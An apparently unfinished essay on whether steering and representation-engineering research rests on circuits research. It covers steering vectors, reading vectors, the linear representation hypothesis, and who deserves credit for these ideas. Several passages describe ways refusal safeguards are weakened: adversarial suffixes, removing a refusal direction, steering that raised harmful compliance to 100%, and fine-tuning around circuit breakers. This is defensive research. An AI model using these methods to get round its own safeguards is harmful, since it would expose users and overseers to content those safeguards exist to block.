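# Does Steering Research Rest on Circuits Research? The Origins of Their Shared Ideas and the Division of Credit

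## Steering research, circuits research and the claim that one rests on the other

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so nobody knows in advance what each one is for. Two lines of research try to address this by studying the inside of the trained network. Circuits research tries to work out how the network computes its answers. Steering research looks for patterns in the network's internal activity that go with some property, such as honesty or politeness, and alters those patterns to change the network's behaviour. Both study the same models and share much of their vocabulary. Researchers disagree about how much steering research owes to circuits research.

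### Activations, directions and the residual stream

Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer and token position, the model holds a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a course unit on steering, gives a typical range of 768 to 12,288 dimensions. The model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with every input. Anyone with the model's files can print both, but Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the numbers come without any explanation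 of what they mean.

The layers of a transformer do not replace the vector that reaches them. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back on:

x(next) = x + f(x)

Here x is the vector before the layer and f(x) is what the layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the first encoding of the token plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues trace the design to earlier networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group.

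A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that the network represents internally. Networks often don't give each feature its own neuron, meaning its own entry in the list of activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper treats features as directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, with the single neuron as a special case. The strength of a feature in an activation a is then the dot product a · d, the sum of the products of their matching entries, where d is the feature's direction. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. Nanda points out that probes are much older than circuits research.

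A toy case with two dimensions in place of several thousand shows how reading and steering fit together. Suppose that at some layer two polite prompts produce the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two rude prompts produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference in means:

v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

This vector has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8). Along d the polite prompts score 6.6 and 6.2 and the rude ones 1.6 and 1.2, so a threshold of 3.9 makes a working probe. Now take a new prompt whose activation is a = (2, 1). It scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, on the rude side. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of v while the model is running:

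a(new) = a + αv

With α = 1, the activation becomes (5, 5) and the score rises to 7.0. The remaining layers then process (5, 5) as usual. Used this way, v is a steering vector, and α sets its strength.

The same addition can change other features too. Suppose formality lies along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to d, and enthusiasm lies along (1, 0), which is not.

| α | Activation | Politeness | Formality | Enthusiasm |
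|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, −3) | −3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Formality does not change, and enthusiasm rises along with politeness. In general, the score along any direction f changes by α(f · v), which is zero only when f and v are perpendicular. If a model has more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so side effects become hard to avoid. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites a case in which steering a real model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

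The arithmetic does not guarantee that the model will write more politely, because a direction can predict politeness well even if the later layers make little use of it. A researcher has to run the model and look at the output.

### What each line of research tries to produce

Circuits research tries to explain a network by describing its parts and how they work together, accurately enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of them. It began in 2020 with the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, which Olah and colleagues opened with a study of the image network InceptionV1. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. The positive weights running into one such neuron from simpler curve detectors were arranged in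 the shape of a curve, while detectors of the opposite orientation inhibited it. To check this account, they used it to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, starting with transformers of at most two layers. They found that certain attention heads, components that move information between tokens, explain how these small models pick up patterns from the text they are given. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's most ambitious goal as specifying a network's entire computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Nanda once had high hopes of reaching that goal. By 2025 he thought that full understanding had not worked out, though he still considered the partial understanding researchers had reached useful.

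Steering research aims to change a model's behaviour. It usually produces a steering vector, along with the layer at which to add it and the strength to use. The researcher collects pairs of prompts that differ in one property, records the activations, subtracts the averages as in the toy case and checks whether adding the result shifts the output. Much of this work is called activation engineering or representation engineering, a programme that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named and set out in *Representation Engineering*. Braun lists the practical attractions: steering usually needs less data than retraining the model, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little computation to apply. The researcher need not know which weights produce the direction or which later components respond to it. Results are uneven, however. Braun tested steering vectors on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's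 behaviour and personality, and steering worked more reliably where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. The main test is whether steering controls the model better than the alternatives, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark that compares steering methods directly with prompting and fine-tuning.

Research on refusal shows how the two fields' aims differ. Nanda describes a study, led by Andy Arditi under his supervision, which found that a single direction in a chat model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. That finding is enough for someone who wants to control refusal, because adding or removing the direction makes the model refuse more or less. Someone who wants to explain refusal would still need to ask which components detect a harmful request, which ones add the refusal direction to the residual stream,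 and how later layers turn it into an apology. The study is also hard to assign to either camp, because Nanda runs a mechanistic interpretability team. The term "mechanistic interpretability" grew out of circuits research, and researchers now dispute its meaning.

### The argument that steering research rests on circuits research

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argued that circuits research and related work had produced almost nothing despite years of investment, and presented representation engineering as the more productive alternative. Hendrycks had a stake in the comparison because he co-authored Zou and colleagues' paper, which had already contrasted its own "top-down" approach with the "bottom-up" study of neurons and circuits. The poster who raised the article for discussion in the forum thread *focus should no longer be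 put into SAEs...?* saw no reason why both kinds of tool could not be valuable.

One could also reply that representation engineering was possible only because circuits research had supplied the ideas behind it. Its successes would then be partly successes of circuits research, and comparing the two track records side by side would credit some results to the wrong field.

On the surface this is plausible. Braun calls the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, "the basis for steering vectors", and a version of that claim opens the list of three with which Olah and colleagues launched circuits research. The Northeastern course teaches its students about superposition, an idea that circuits researchers developed at length, before it teaches them to steer. But Braun also derives steering from word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language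 software used to stand for words, and from probes. Wu and colleagues, who treat the linear representation hypothesis as a key assumption, cite both word-vector research and circuits research for it. These remarks do not settle who owes what to whom. It helps to write the argument out, with X standing for whichever idea is in question:

1. Steering research needs idea X.
2. X came from circuits research.
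3. Steering researchers got X from circuits research.
4. Without circuits research, steering researchers would not have had X in time.

Therefore circuits research deserves part of the credit for what steering research has achieved.

Four ideas are serious candidates for X: the linear representation hypothesis, superposition, activation patching and activation addition. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Activation patching replaces part of a model's activations on one input with those from another, to test what that part causes. Activation addition, the operation in the toy case, adds a vector to the activations as the model runs. The argument has to succeed separately for each idea, since a circuits origin for activation patching would not show where activation addition came from.

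X also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. A modest claim is that some concepts correspond roughly to directions. Olah and colleagues make the much bolder claim that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. Steering a model towards politeness requires only the modest claim, and only for politeness. If a defender of circuits research supports premise 1 with the modest claim and premise 2 with the bold one, the argument fails even if both premises are true.

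"Needs" in premise 1 can mean that a method works only if X is true of the network, or that its inventor had to think of X first. Someone who had never heard of the linear representation hypothesis could subtract one average from another, add the result to a model's activations and find that it works. Its success would still depend on how the network represents the concept, and Braun suspects that steering fails where a straight line approximates that representation poorly. But a method can depend on a fact about networks without its inventor owing credit to the people who described that fact. Only the second meaning leads to the other premises.

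The circuits researchers themselves cast doubt on Premise 2. Olah and colleagues wrote that their claims about features, and about the same features recurring across different networks, "aren't totally novel". Premise 3 could still hold, because an old idea can reach a new field through a recent and vivid restatement. The people who restated it then deserve credit for passing it on, though less than they would for originating it. Citations, acknowledgements and the careers of the people involved are evidence of whether this happened, but imperfect evidence, because authors cite works they read only after doing the research and leave out conversations that mattered.

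Premise 4 is about what would have happened otherwise, and the words "in time" need a date. A reasonable choice is 2023, when activation addition and representation engineering both appeared under those names. Anyone who doubts the premise will point to other ways the same ideas could have arisen, and probes are an obvious one. The forum post *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* says that Zou and colleagues had not shown that their method added much to linear probes. If that is right, anyone who knew about linear probes could have developed much of representation engineering.

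Even with all four premises, the conclusion needs the further principle that whoever supplies an indispensable idea shares the credit for its results. Most people would accept some form of this principle, but it extends credit further than a defender of circuits research might want. If it gives circuits research a share of the credit for steering's successes, it may also give research on word vectors a share of the credit for the successes of both. The conclusion can also hold without premise 4. Charles Darwin still gets credit for the theory of natural selection, even though Alfred Russel Wallace would have published it without him.

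### Four kinds of dependence

The phrase "rests on" covers several relations, and a defender of circuits research may prove one while a critic denies another. Two lines of research share an assumption when the methods of both work only if the same thing is true of networks. One line derives historically from the other when its researchers took an idea from the other. It uses the other's tools when its researchers work with software, trained components or experimental techniques that the other produced. It needs the other counterfactually when its work would not have happened, or would have come much later, without the other.

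Each can be true without the others, as a hypothetical example shows. A steering team wants to make a chatbot more polite, and a circuits team works in another city.

In the first version of the story, the steering team steers a model by adding a difference in means. It got the idea that features are directions from word vectors, and so did the circuits team. Neither team has read the other's work or used its software. They share an assumption, but the steering work would have gone the same way if the circuits team had never existed.

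In another version of the story, the steering team does read one of the circuits team's articles, about a neuron that responds to polite text, and gets the idea of altering activations from it. The team then writes its own software and trains a complicated, curved transformation of the activations, which does not require politeness to be a direction. It would have got the same idea a week later from a paper on image models that was next on its reading list. Circuits research is part of this steering work's history, but the work does not assume that politeness is a direction, use the circuits team's tools or depend on the article for its idea.

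The steering team could also borrow only a tool from the circuits team. It might already have its curved method from its own earlier work on images, and download the circuits team's program for recording activations to save a few days of programming. The program copies numbers from one place to another, so it would work just as well if no concept corresponded to a direction.

Counterfactual need can occur without any of the others when one field creates the conditions for another to start. Suppose that the circuits team's striking pictures of curve detectors persuade a foundation to fund research on the insides of neural networks. The steering team finds the pictures unconvincing and borrows nothing from them, but it applies for the money and could not have started without it. The polite chatbot would then not have existed without the circuits team, even though no idea, assumption or tool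 passed between the two teams.

These relations contribute differently to the argument for shared credit. A shared assumption supports only the weaker reading of premise 1, since both lines of research may have inherited it. Historical derivation would establish premise 3 but not premise 2, which requires that the idea was original to circuits research. Use of tools can justify separate credit, though usually for particular studies rather than a whole programme. Counterfactual need, which premise 4 requires, is the hardest to establish because nobody can rerun the years from 2020 to 2023 without the Distill articles. The nearest substitute is to find people who had little or no contact with circuits research and see whether, and when, they arrived at the same idea.

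## Representation engineering: its methods and the sources it names

Zou and colleagues cite several of the main circuits papers, so they were not outsiders to that research. Their 2023 paper is a good place to look for earlier influences because they describe each operation and list the work they built on.

### Finding a direction

Zou and colleagues call their basic procedure Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT, after the imaging methods that build a picture of the inside of a body. In a plain-language summary, they compare it to watching a person's brain in an MRI scanner during different tasks.

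The researcher first writes prompts that bring out the property of interest. For a concept such as truthfulness or risk, each prompt shows the model a text, asks how much of the concept the text contains, and stops just before the answer. For something the model does, such as lying, the researcher sets the same task twice with opposite instructions. To find a direction for honesty, the team took true statements and instructed the model to be honest in one version and dishonest in the other. The wording of the prompt matters a good deal, since the directions were much less accurate when the team used the texts alone, without the surrounding question.

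The team then records activations. For a concept, they usually do this at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to predict the answer. For lying or honesty, they do it at every token of the response, because the instruction applies to the whole response.

They then fit a direction, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. They pair up the activations, subtract one member of each pair from the other, and apply PCA to the differences. They call the first component the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

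When the pairs come from opposite instructions, the team reverses the sign of every other difference before applying PCA, because PCA normally starts by subtracting the average of its data. In the toy case from the previous section, pairing the polite and rude prompts in order and subtracting gives (3, 4) both times. The average is also (3, 4), so both points become (0, 0) and PCA has no direction to find. With one sign reversed, the points are (3, 4) and (−3, −4). Their average is zero, and they spread out along (0.6, 0.8), the same direction that the difference in means gave.

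On real data the two methods can disagree. A difference in means uses the labels "polite" and "rude", while PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which may reflect something irrelevant such as the length of the text. Zou and colleagues report that, for this kind of reason, a small fraction of their runs on question-answering tests may do much worse than average. PCA also doesn't identify which end of the axis is the honest one. They used a few labelled examples to identify that end and to choose the layer, so their description of the method as unsupervised applies only to fitting the axis.

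### Testing whether the direction matters

The paper sets out four kinds of test to check that a direction does more than predict a property. A correlation test checks whether the direction predicts the property in new data, and a manipulation test checks whether strengthening or weakening it changes the output. In a termination test, researchers remove the direction and measure what the model can no longer do, as in lesion studies in neuroscience. In a recovery test, they then put the direction back and check whether the ability returns.

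The team ran the first three tests on utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the person in it, using the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, found the direction that best predicted utility, but adding or subtracting that direction changed the model's text little or not at all. Another direction, computed as the difference between the activations for a word and its antonym, predicted utility and steered the model well, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA had a substantial effect in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall.

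This is one experiment on one concept, and it tested steering indirectly. A sentiment classifier scored the model's continuations of 250 unfinished scenarios, and more cheerful continuations counted as having higher utility. Still, the best method was the simplest one, which uses labels, and this is some evidence against the view that PCA is the important part of LAT.

### Changing the model's behaviour

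The simplest way to control a model with a reading vector v is to add it to the activations or subtract it, as in the toy case. The researcher can also remove the direction altogether:

a(new) = a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

In the toy case, this turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), whose politeness score is zero. A conditional version adds v where the activation already points towards the concept and subtracts it where the activation points away, which exaggerates a distinction the model already makes. The team applied this version to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, using a direction for harmfulness. The unmodified model refused only 16% of harmful requests when the team attached a string of characters that an algorithm had designed to defeat refusals. The conditional method raised this to 83% but lowered the share of harmless requests the model followed from 98% to 92%.

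A reading vector shifts the model's activations in the same direction for every input. Zou and colleagues also tried contrast vectors, which they compute for each input by running it with two opposed instructions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. This works better but takes more than three times the computation. To avoid the extra computation, they trained small matrices, attached to the model's attention weights, to produce the activations that steering would have produced. They call this Low-Rank Representation Adaptation, or LoRRA. Because it changes the model itself, it is somewhere between steering and ordinary fine-tuning.

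The paper's best-known result is on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model's answer is whichever option it gives the highest probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two Llama 2 chat models.

| Method | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
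| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The improvement of 18.1 percentage points that they report in their introduction is the difference between the 13B model's score with contrast vectors (54.0%) and its score with no examples in its prompt and no intervention (35.9%). The gain is smaller against a different baseline, in which the team asked the models to describe in words how truthful each answer was and scored the options by those ratings. This method needs no access to activations, and with it the 13B model reached 50.3%, only 3.7 points below the contrast vector. The 7B model rated answers poorly, and the contrast vector was still 15.7 points ahead.

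The fixed reading vector improved the larger model by only 6.5 points, so most of the gain came from computing a new vector for each question, which doesn't require honesty to be a single fixed direction. The TruthfulQA result is therefore weaker evidence for a general "honesty direction" than it first appears.

### Later safety methods

Two defences from 2024 use LoRRA's idea of training a model towards chosen activations. Nathaniel Li (one of Zou's co-authors) and colleagues introduced one of them, unlearning by representation misdirection, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of biological weapons. They train the model so that text on the dangerous subject produces activations close to a random vector, while activations on other text stay roughly the same. The vector is random, so it doesn't represent any concept. The method works only if later layers can do little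 with the scrambled activations, but it doesn't require dangerous knowledge to lie along a line.

The other defence, "circuit breakers", is named after the electrical safety device, not the circuits of circuits research. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) explained that ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse a harmful request at the outset, and that a prompt that gets past this first check can usually extract the whole answer. Circuit breaking instead uses training to disrupt the activations that accompany the harmful answer itself, so the model's output breaks down whenever it starts to produce such an answer, however the user phrased the request.

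Zou's company, Gray Swan AI, ran a public contest in which people tried to break models with this defence and other models. According to Zou, contestants broke all the other models within about an hour, while some of the protected ones remained unbroken a month later. The company was testing its own product, and contestants could only send prompts. Zou thought that someone with access to the model's weights could probably still get around the defence, for instance by fine-tuning.

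Circuit breaking requires the activations for harmful answers to differ from those for harmless answers in a way that training can detect. The harmful activations could occupy a region of any shape, because the method does not depend on a single direction. Neither defence requires anyone to know which components of the network compute the harmful content. If circuits research influenced these methods, it must have done so through a more general idea, such as that a network's internal activity is worth intervening on.

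### Neuroscience and closer relatives

Zou and colleagues introduce their programme with a comparison from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, as David Barack and John Krakauer call it after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, is that thinking results from specific connections between neurons. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, is that thinking results from patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons, which scientists can study without tracing each connection. The team associates circuits research with the Sherringtonian view and its own work with the Hopfieldian view. Zou later illustrated the idea with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

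"Representation Engineering" says in its introduction that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". This is hard to reconcile with its related-work section, which cites research on word vectors, the latent spaces of image generators, concept vectors and probes, and describes the paper as building on a long line of such work. All of those involve patterns spread across many units. The claim is defensible only in the narrow sense that nobody had yet declared the approach a research programme and given it a name.

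Neuroscience supplied part of the vocabulary and the model for the lesion-style tests, but the related-work section cites much closer precedents for the operations themselves. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found directions for truth without labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to receive consistent truth values. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the directions found by probes to see which tasks the model then performed worse on. Kenneth Li and colleagues edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful, and Turner and colleagues steered with the difference between the activations for two prompts. None of these earlier works belongs to the Circuits thread or to the series that continued it at the AI company Anthropic.

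### How the paper uses circuits research

Zou and colleagues cite most of the circuits papers in their bibliography for contrast. They give the opening article of the Circuits thread and three later studies as examples of research that has found circuits. They then object that finding circuits takes considerable manual effort and that circuits probably cannot explain a whole network, even in principle.

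In one place, *Representation Engineering* cites a result from circuits research to support its own argument. When it criticises methods that interpret neurons one at a time, it points out that networks spread their representations over many neurons. It cites four works for this, including the 2022 paper on superposition from Anthropic's circuits team. But the oldest of the four is Geoffrey Hinton's 1984 paper on distributed representations, so the point was also available from outside circuits research.

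Zou and colleagues begin their in-principle argument against circuits with an experiment on image networks. Andreas Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that networks with residual connections, which transformers also have, keep working surprisingly well with an entire layer deleted. Later studies found something similar in language models. The residual stream helps explain this, since deleting a layer removes just one term from the sum. If each layer only refines an estimate that other layers also refine, no single layer is essential. Zou and colleagues conclude that the findings are incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

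The findings are evidence against the view that every behaviour depends on one chain of indispensable parts. They don't show that circuits are absent, because a circuit with backup components would survive the same damage, and a network can keep most of its overall accuracy while losing a particular skill that depended on the deleted layer. This resilience makes circuits harder to identify by deleting components, which is more a practical difficulty than an objection in principle.

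An appendix to the paper compares the two approaches. It associates circuits research with neurons, small mechanisms and building upwards, and representation engineering with psychology, larger units and breaking a problem down. It also contains the authors' most direct answer to whether representation engineering depends on circuits research. They write that "Representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability", just as biology is not applied chemistry.

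That comparison concerns levels of explanation. A biologist who explains migration without mentioning molecules may still use chemical dyes and have learned from chemists. In the same way, representation engineering could be a separate level of study and still have taken ideas or tools from circuits research. The paper allows for overlap and calls for research that connects the two levels.

"Representation Engineering" also argues, in its appendix, that working from the bottom up is a poor way to control a complex system, since changing one mechanism can have unexpected effects on the rest. The paper's own experiments suggest that working from the top down has the same problem. Steering the 13B chat model towards happiness raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0% to 100%.

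Taken at face value, this record suggests that the method came mainly from earlier representation research and that circuits research was mainly something to argue against. But authors can be influenced by work they disagree with, and representation engineering takes part of its identity as a "top-down" programme from the "bottom-up" work it opposes. References also show only direct sources. If Turner and colleagues took ideas from circuits research, representation engineering may have received them indirectly, without needing to cite the original.

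Sorting the papers in the bibliography into separate traditions would put Martin Wattenberg in more than one, because he co-wrote the 2018 paper on concept vectors, Kenneth Li and colleagues' work on truthful answers, and Anthropic's paper on superposition. Burns had written a paper with Hendrycks before his work on truth directions, so they could have shared ideas in conversation as well as in print.

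### Was it new?

Yonatan Belinkov, who studies language models at the Technion in Israel, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that the paper was important work but failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes this as one of several complaints from natural language processing researchers who felt that newcomers were reinventing the field's methods.

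The current version of the paper cites much of this research, including Belinkov's survey of probes, although some of the references may have been added later. But the related-work section leaves out the steering vectors that Nishant Subramani and colleagues published in 2022, which Saphra and Wiegreffe list alongside those of Turner and colleagues. Belinkov also wanted the paper to engage with the older research, not just cite it. One practical lesson from that research was that, without careful controls, a probe can seem to extract more information from random vectors than from those of a trained model.

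If Belinkov's complaint is right, it weakens the case that steering needed circuits research, because close precedents existed elsewhere. But to the extent that Zou and colleagues did not know those precedents, they cannot have taken their ideas from them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific objection in *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a reply to Alexander's enthusiastic blog post about the method. Greenblatt thought that LAT should be compared with a linear probe, and that the probe had read the concept just as well in the experiment on utility. He also didn't think that working without labels was much of an advantage in practice. LAT works only if the concept is the main thing that varies in the data, and someone has to construct the data that way.

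He also doubted whether a direction for lying shows that the model is about to lie, since it might only reflect that the text contains lies. Some of the team's own observations support this doubt. Their lie detector responded to phrases in which the model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and a similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text.

The obvious reply is that LAT can change a model's behaviour as well as read its activations. Greenblatt links to a similar response Hendrycks gave to an earlier objection of the same kind. The utility experiment supports this reply, since the ordinary probe hardly steered the model. Greenblatt accepted the point but answered that a difference in means was already a known technique and could do both. He thought anyone who cares about control for its own sake should compare the method with fine-tuning.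 Wu and colleagues later made such comparisons possible by scoring methods separately on detecting a concept and on steering towards it in longer texts.

Greenblatt credited the paper with a clear framework, with combining reading and control so that each can check the other, and with showing in more cases than before that labels are sometimes unnecessary. On that assessment, its originality lies in how it combined existing methods. The methods he names are linear probes and differences in means, which both assume that a concept corresponds at least roughly to a direction.

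## The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, which researchers assume when they use probes and steering vectors. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the hypothesis as the foundation of representation engineering. Researchers use the name for claims of very different strength, so whether that description is right depends on the version of the hypothesis.

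### Subspace, measurement and intervention

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of calling a concept linear. In the subspace sense, changing the concept always moves the model's vectors along the same line, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones.

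To connect these senses, they look at the last step of a language model, where the mathematics is simple. By then the model has turned the text into a final activation λ. It also stores a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word coming next is proportional to exp(λ · γ). For a text that must continue with "king" or "queen", this gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

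The difference between the two word vectors is therefore already a linear probe for gender. If the differences for all such word pairs are parallel, one direction g works as the probe for every pair, so the subspace sense leads to the measurement sense.

Steering adds a vector s to λ, which changes the log-odds of a female word in proportion to s · g. To leave the choice between English and French unchanged, s must also be perpendicular to the direction for language, so it can differ from g, the direction that measures gender. In a toy case with two dimensions, let gender be g = (1, 0) and language be l = (1, 1). Adding g raises the log-odds of both a female word and a French word by 1. Adding s = (1, −1) raises the log-odds of a female word by 1 and doesn't change the log-odds of a French word.

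Park and colleagues get from one direction to the other with what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for working out lengths and angles, and the dot product is the usual one. Training gives no reason to prefer the dot product here, because someone could stretch or skew all the word vectors, make the opposite adjustment to λ, and leave every probability the same. Park and colleagues choose a rule that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as gender and language can. In the toy case, this matrix does it:

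M = [ 1 −1 ; −1 2 ]

The new inner product of g and l is g · (Ml) = (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. Multiplying by M also turns each measuring direction into a steering direction, since Mg = (1, −1) and Ml = (0, 1). They prove that this works in general if the model has enough independent concepts to span the space. For a real model, they estimate M from how its word vectors vary across the vocabulary.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, pairs of words that differed in the concept lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After the text "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector at a strength of 0.4 made "queen" the most likely and moved "king" out of the top five.

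Park and colleagues' proofs cover only the final layer, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) objects to using them to justify claims about earlier layers. Most steering is done in the middle layers, where experiments usually find the clearest linear structure, though nobody has yet explained why. The right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem, since *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the method, reports that they appear almost everywhere, even between concepts that should not be independent.

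The difference between measuring and steering does not depend on those right angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that probes and steering vectors change in opposite ways when the units change. If someone doubles the first entry of every activation, a steering vector's first entry must double too, but a probe's must halve to give the same scores. Yao and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a family of claims in which evidence for one does not automatically support another. In Zou and colleagues' experiment on utility, for example, the direction that predicted utility best hardly steered the model.

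### Word vectors and concept activation vectors

In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported that the word vectors inside a network trained to predict text support a kind of arithmetic. Real word vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. Let "man" be (1, 1), "woman" (2, 4), "king" (6, 2) and "queen" (7.1, 4.8). Then

king − man + woman = (6, 2) − (1, 1) + (2, 4) = (7, 5)

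and the nearest word is "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is (1, 3), and the same step takes "king" almost exactly to "queen". A researcher who steers a model does the same thing, subtracting to isolate a property and adding the result somewhere else. But Mikolov and colleagues worked with a finished table of word vectors and looked up the nearest entry, whereas a steered model has to go on computing with the altered activation.

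The arithmetic was less dependable than its most famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one, the Big Analogy Test Set. Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from the larger set and found directions for nearly all of them. The two results are compatible because an analogy test requires the arithmetic to produce the right word, while Park and colleagues tested only whether the vector differences agreed more than they would by chance.

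Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used the idea to change a system's behaviour in 2016. They wanted to stop word vectors from associating jobs such as programming with men. They took the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he", used PCA to find the main direction among them, and subtracted the part of each job's vector that lay along that direction. Zou and colleagues' formula for removing a reading vector likewise subtracts the part of an activation that lies along the reading vector.

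In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues extended concept directions to the hidden layers of image-recognition networks. To find a direction for stripes, they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the network's activations for both, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector". They then calculated the share of zebra pictures for which a tiny push along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". They were already asking whether a direction matters to the output, though they calculated the effect of a tiny push rather than applying a large one. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) lists concept activation vectors as part of the groundwork for steering.

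### What circuits research added

By 2018 researchers had many examples of concepts that corresponded to directions. With their bolder claim that features are the fundamental units of networks, Olah and colleagues turned this collection of examples into a general theory two years later. Elhage and colleagues wrote the theory as a formula in their 2022 paper on superposition:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

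Each W is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. The formula is meant to describe the whole activation, including features that nobody has thought to look for. Mikolov, Bolukbasi and Kim each chose a concept and asked whether it had a direction, so they did not need to describe the whole activation.

Lee and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with popularizing the name. They found only three earlier papers that used the phrase or a close variant, the oldest a 1976 study of how people picture numbers along a line. The phrase appeared in 11 new papers in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

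In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who leads the circuits team, traces the intuition behind the hypothesis to the word-vector results "and even further", rather than to his own team's work. He writes that the work on superposition built heavily on that intuition.

A bold theory can still be valuable if it leads people to look for things they would otherwise miss. A dispute over how a language model represents the board game Othello is a good example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then tried to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but small neural networks used as probes did well, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

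Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg re-examined the model in 2023. Linear probes for black and white discs were right only 62% to 75% of the time, according to Lee and colleagues' survey. Accuracy rose to 99% in one of the middle layers when the probes instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

This is because the model predicts the moves of both players in turn. Suppose it represents "this disc belongs to the player to move" by the vector u and "this disc belongs to the opponent" by −u. A black disc then produces u when black is about to move and −u when white is. Over a game, the vectors for black discs average about zero, as do those for white discs, so the difference in means is also about zero. If the researcher instead groups discs by whether they belong to the player to move or the opponent, the difference is 2u. Nanda and his co-authors could also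 change the model's predicted moves by adding vectors in these directions.

Anthropic's update counts this exchange as evidence for the hypothesis. The exchange is good evidence that when a linear probe fails, researchers may have chosen the wrong feature. It also illustrates Lee and colleagues' criticism that a defender of the hypothesis can answer any counterexample by redefining the feature. They propose that anyone who calls a feature linear should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether they mean that a probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. The Othello result meets this standard because the new features were specific and the researchers tested both reading and controlling them.

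### What steering needs to be true

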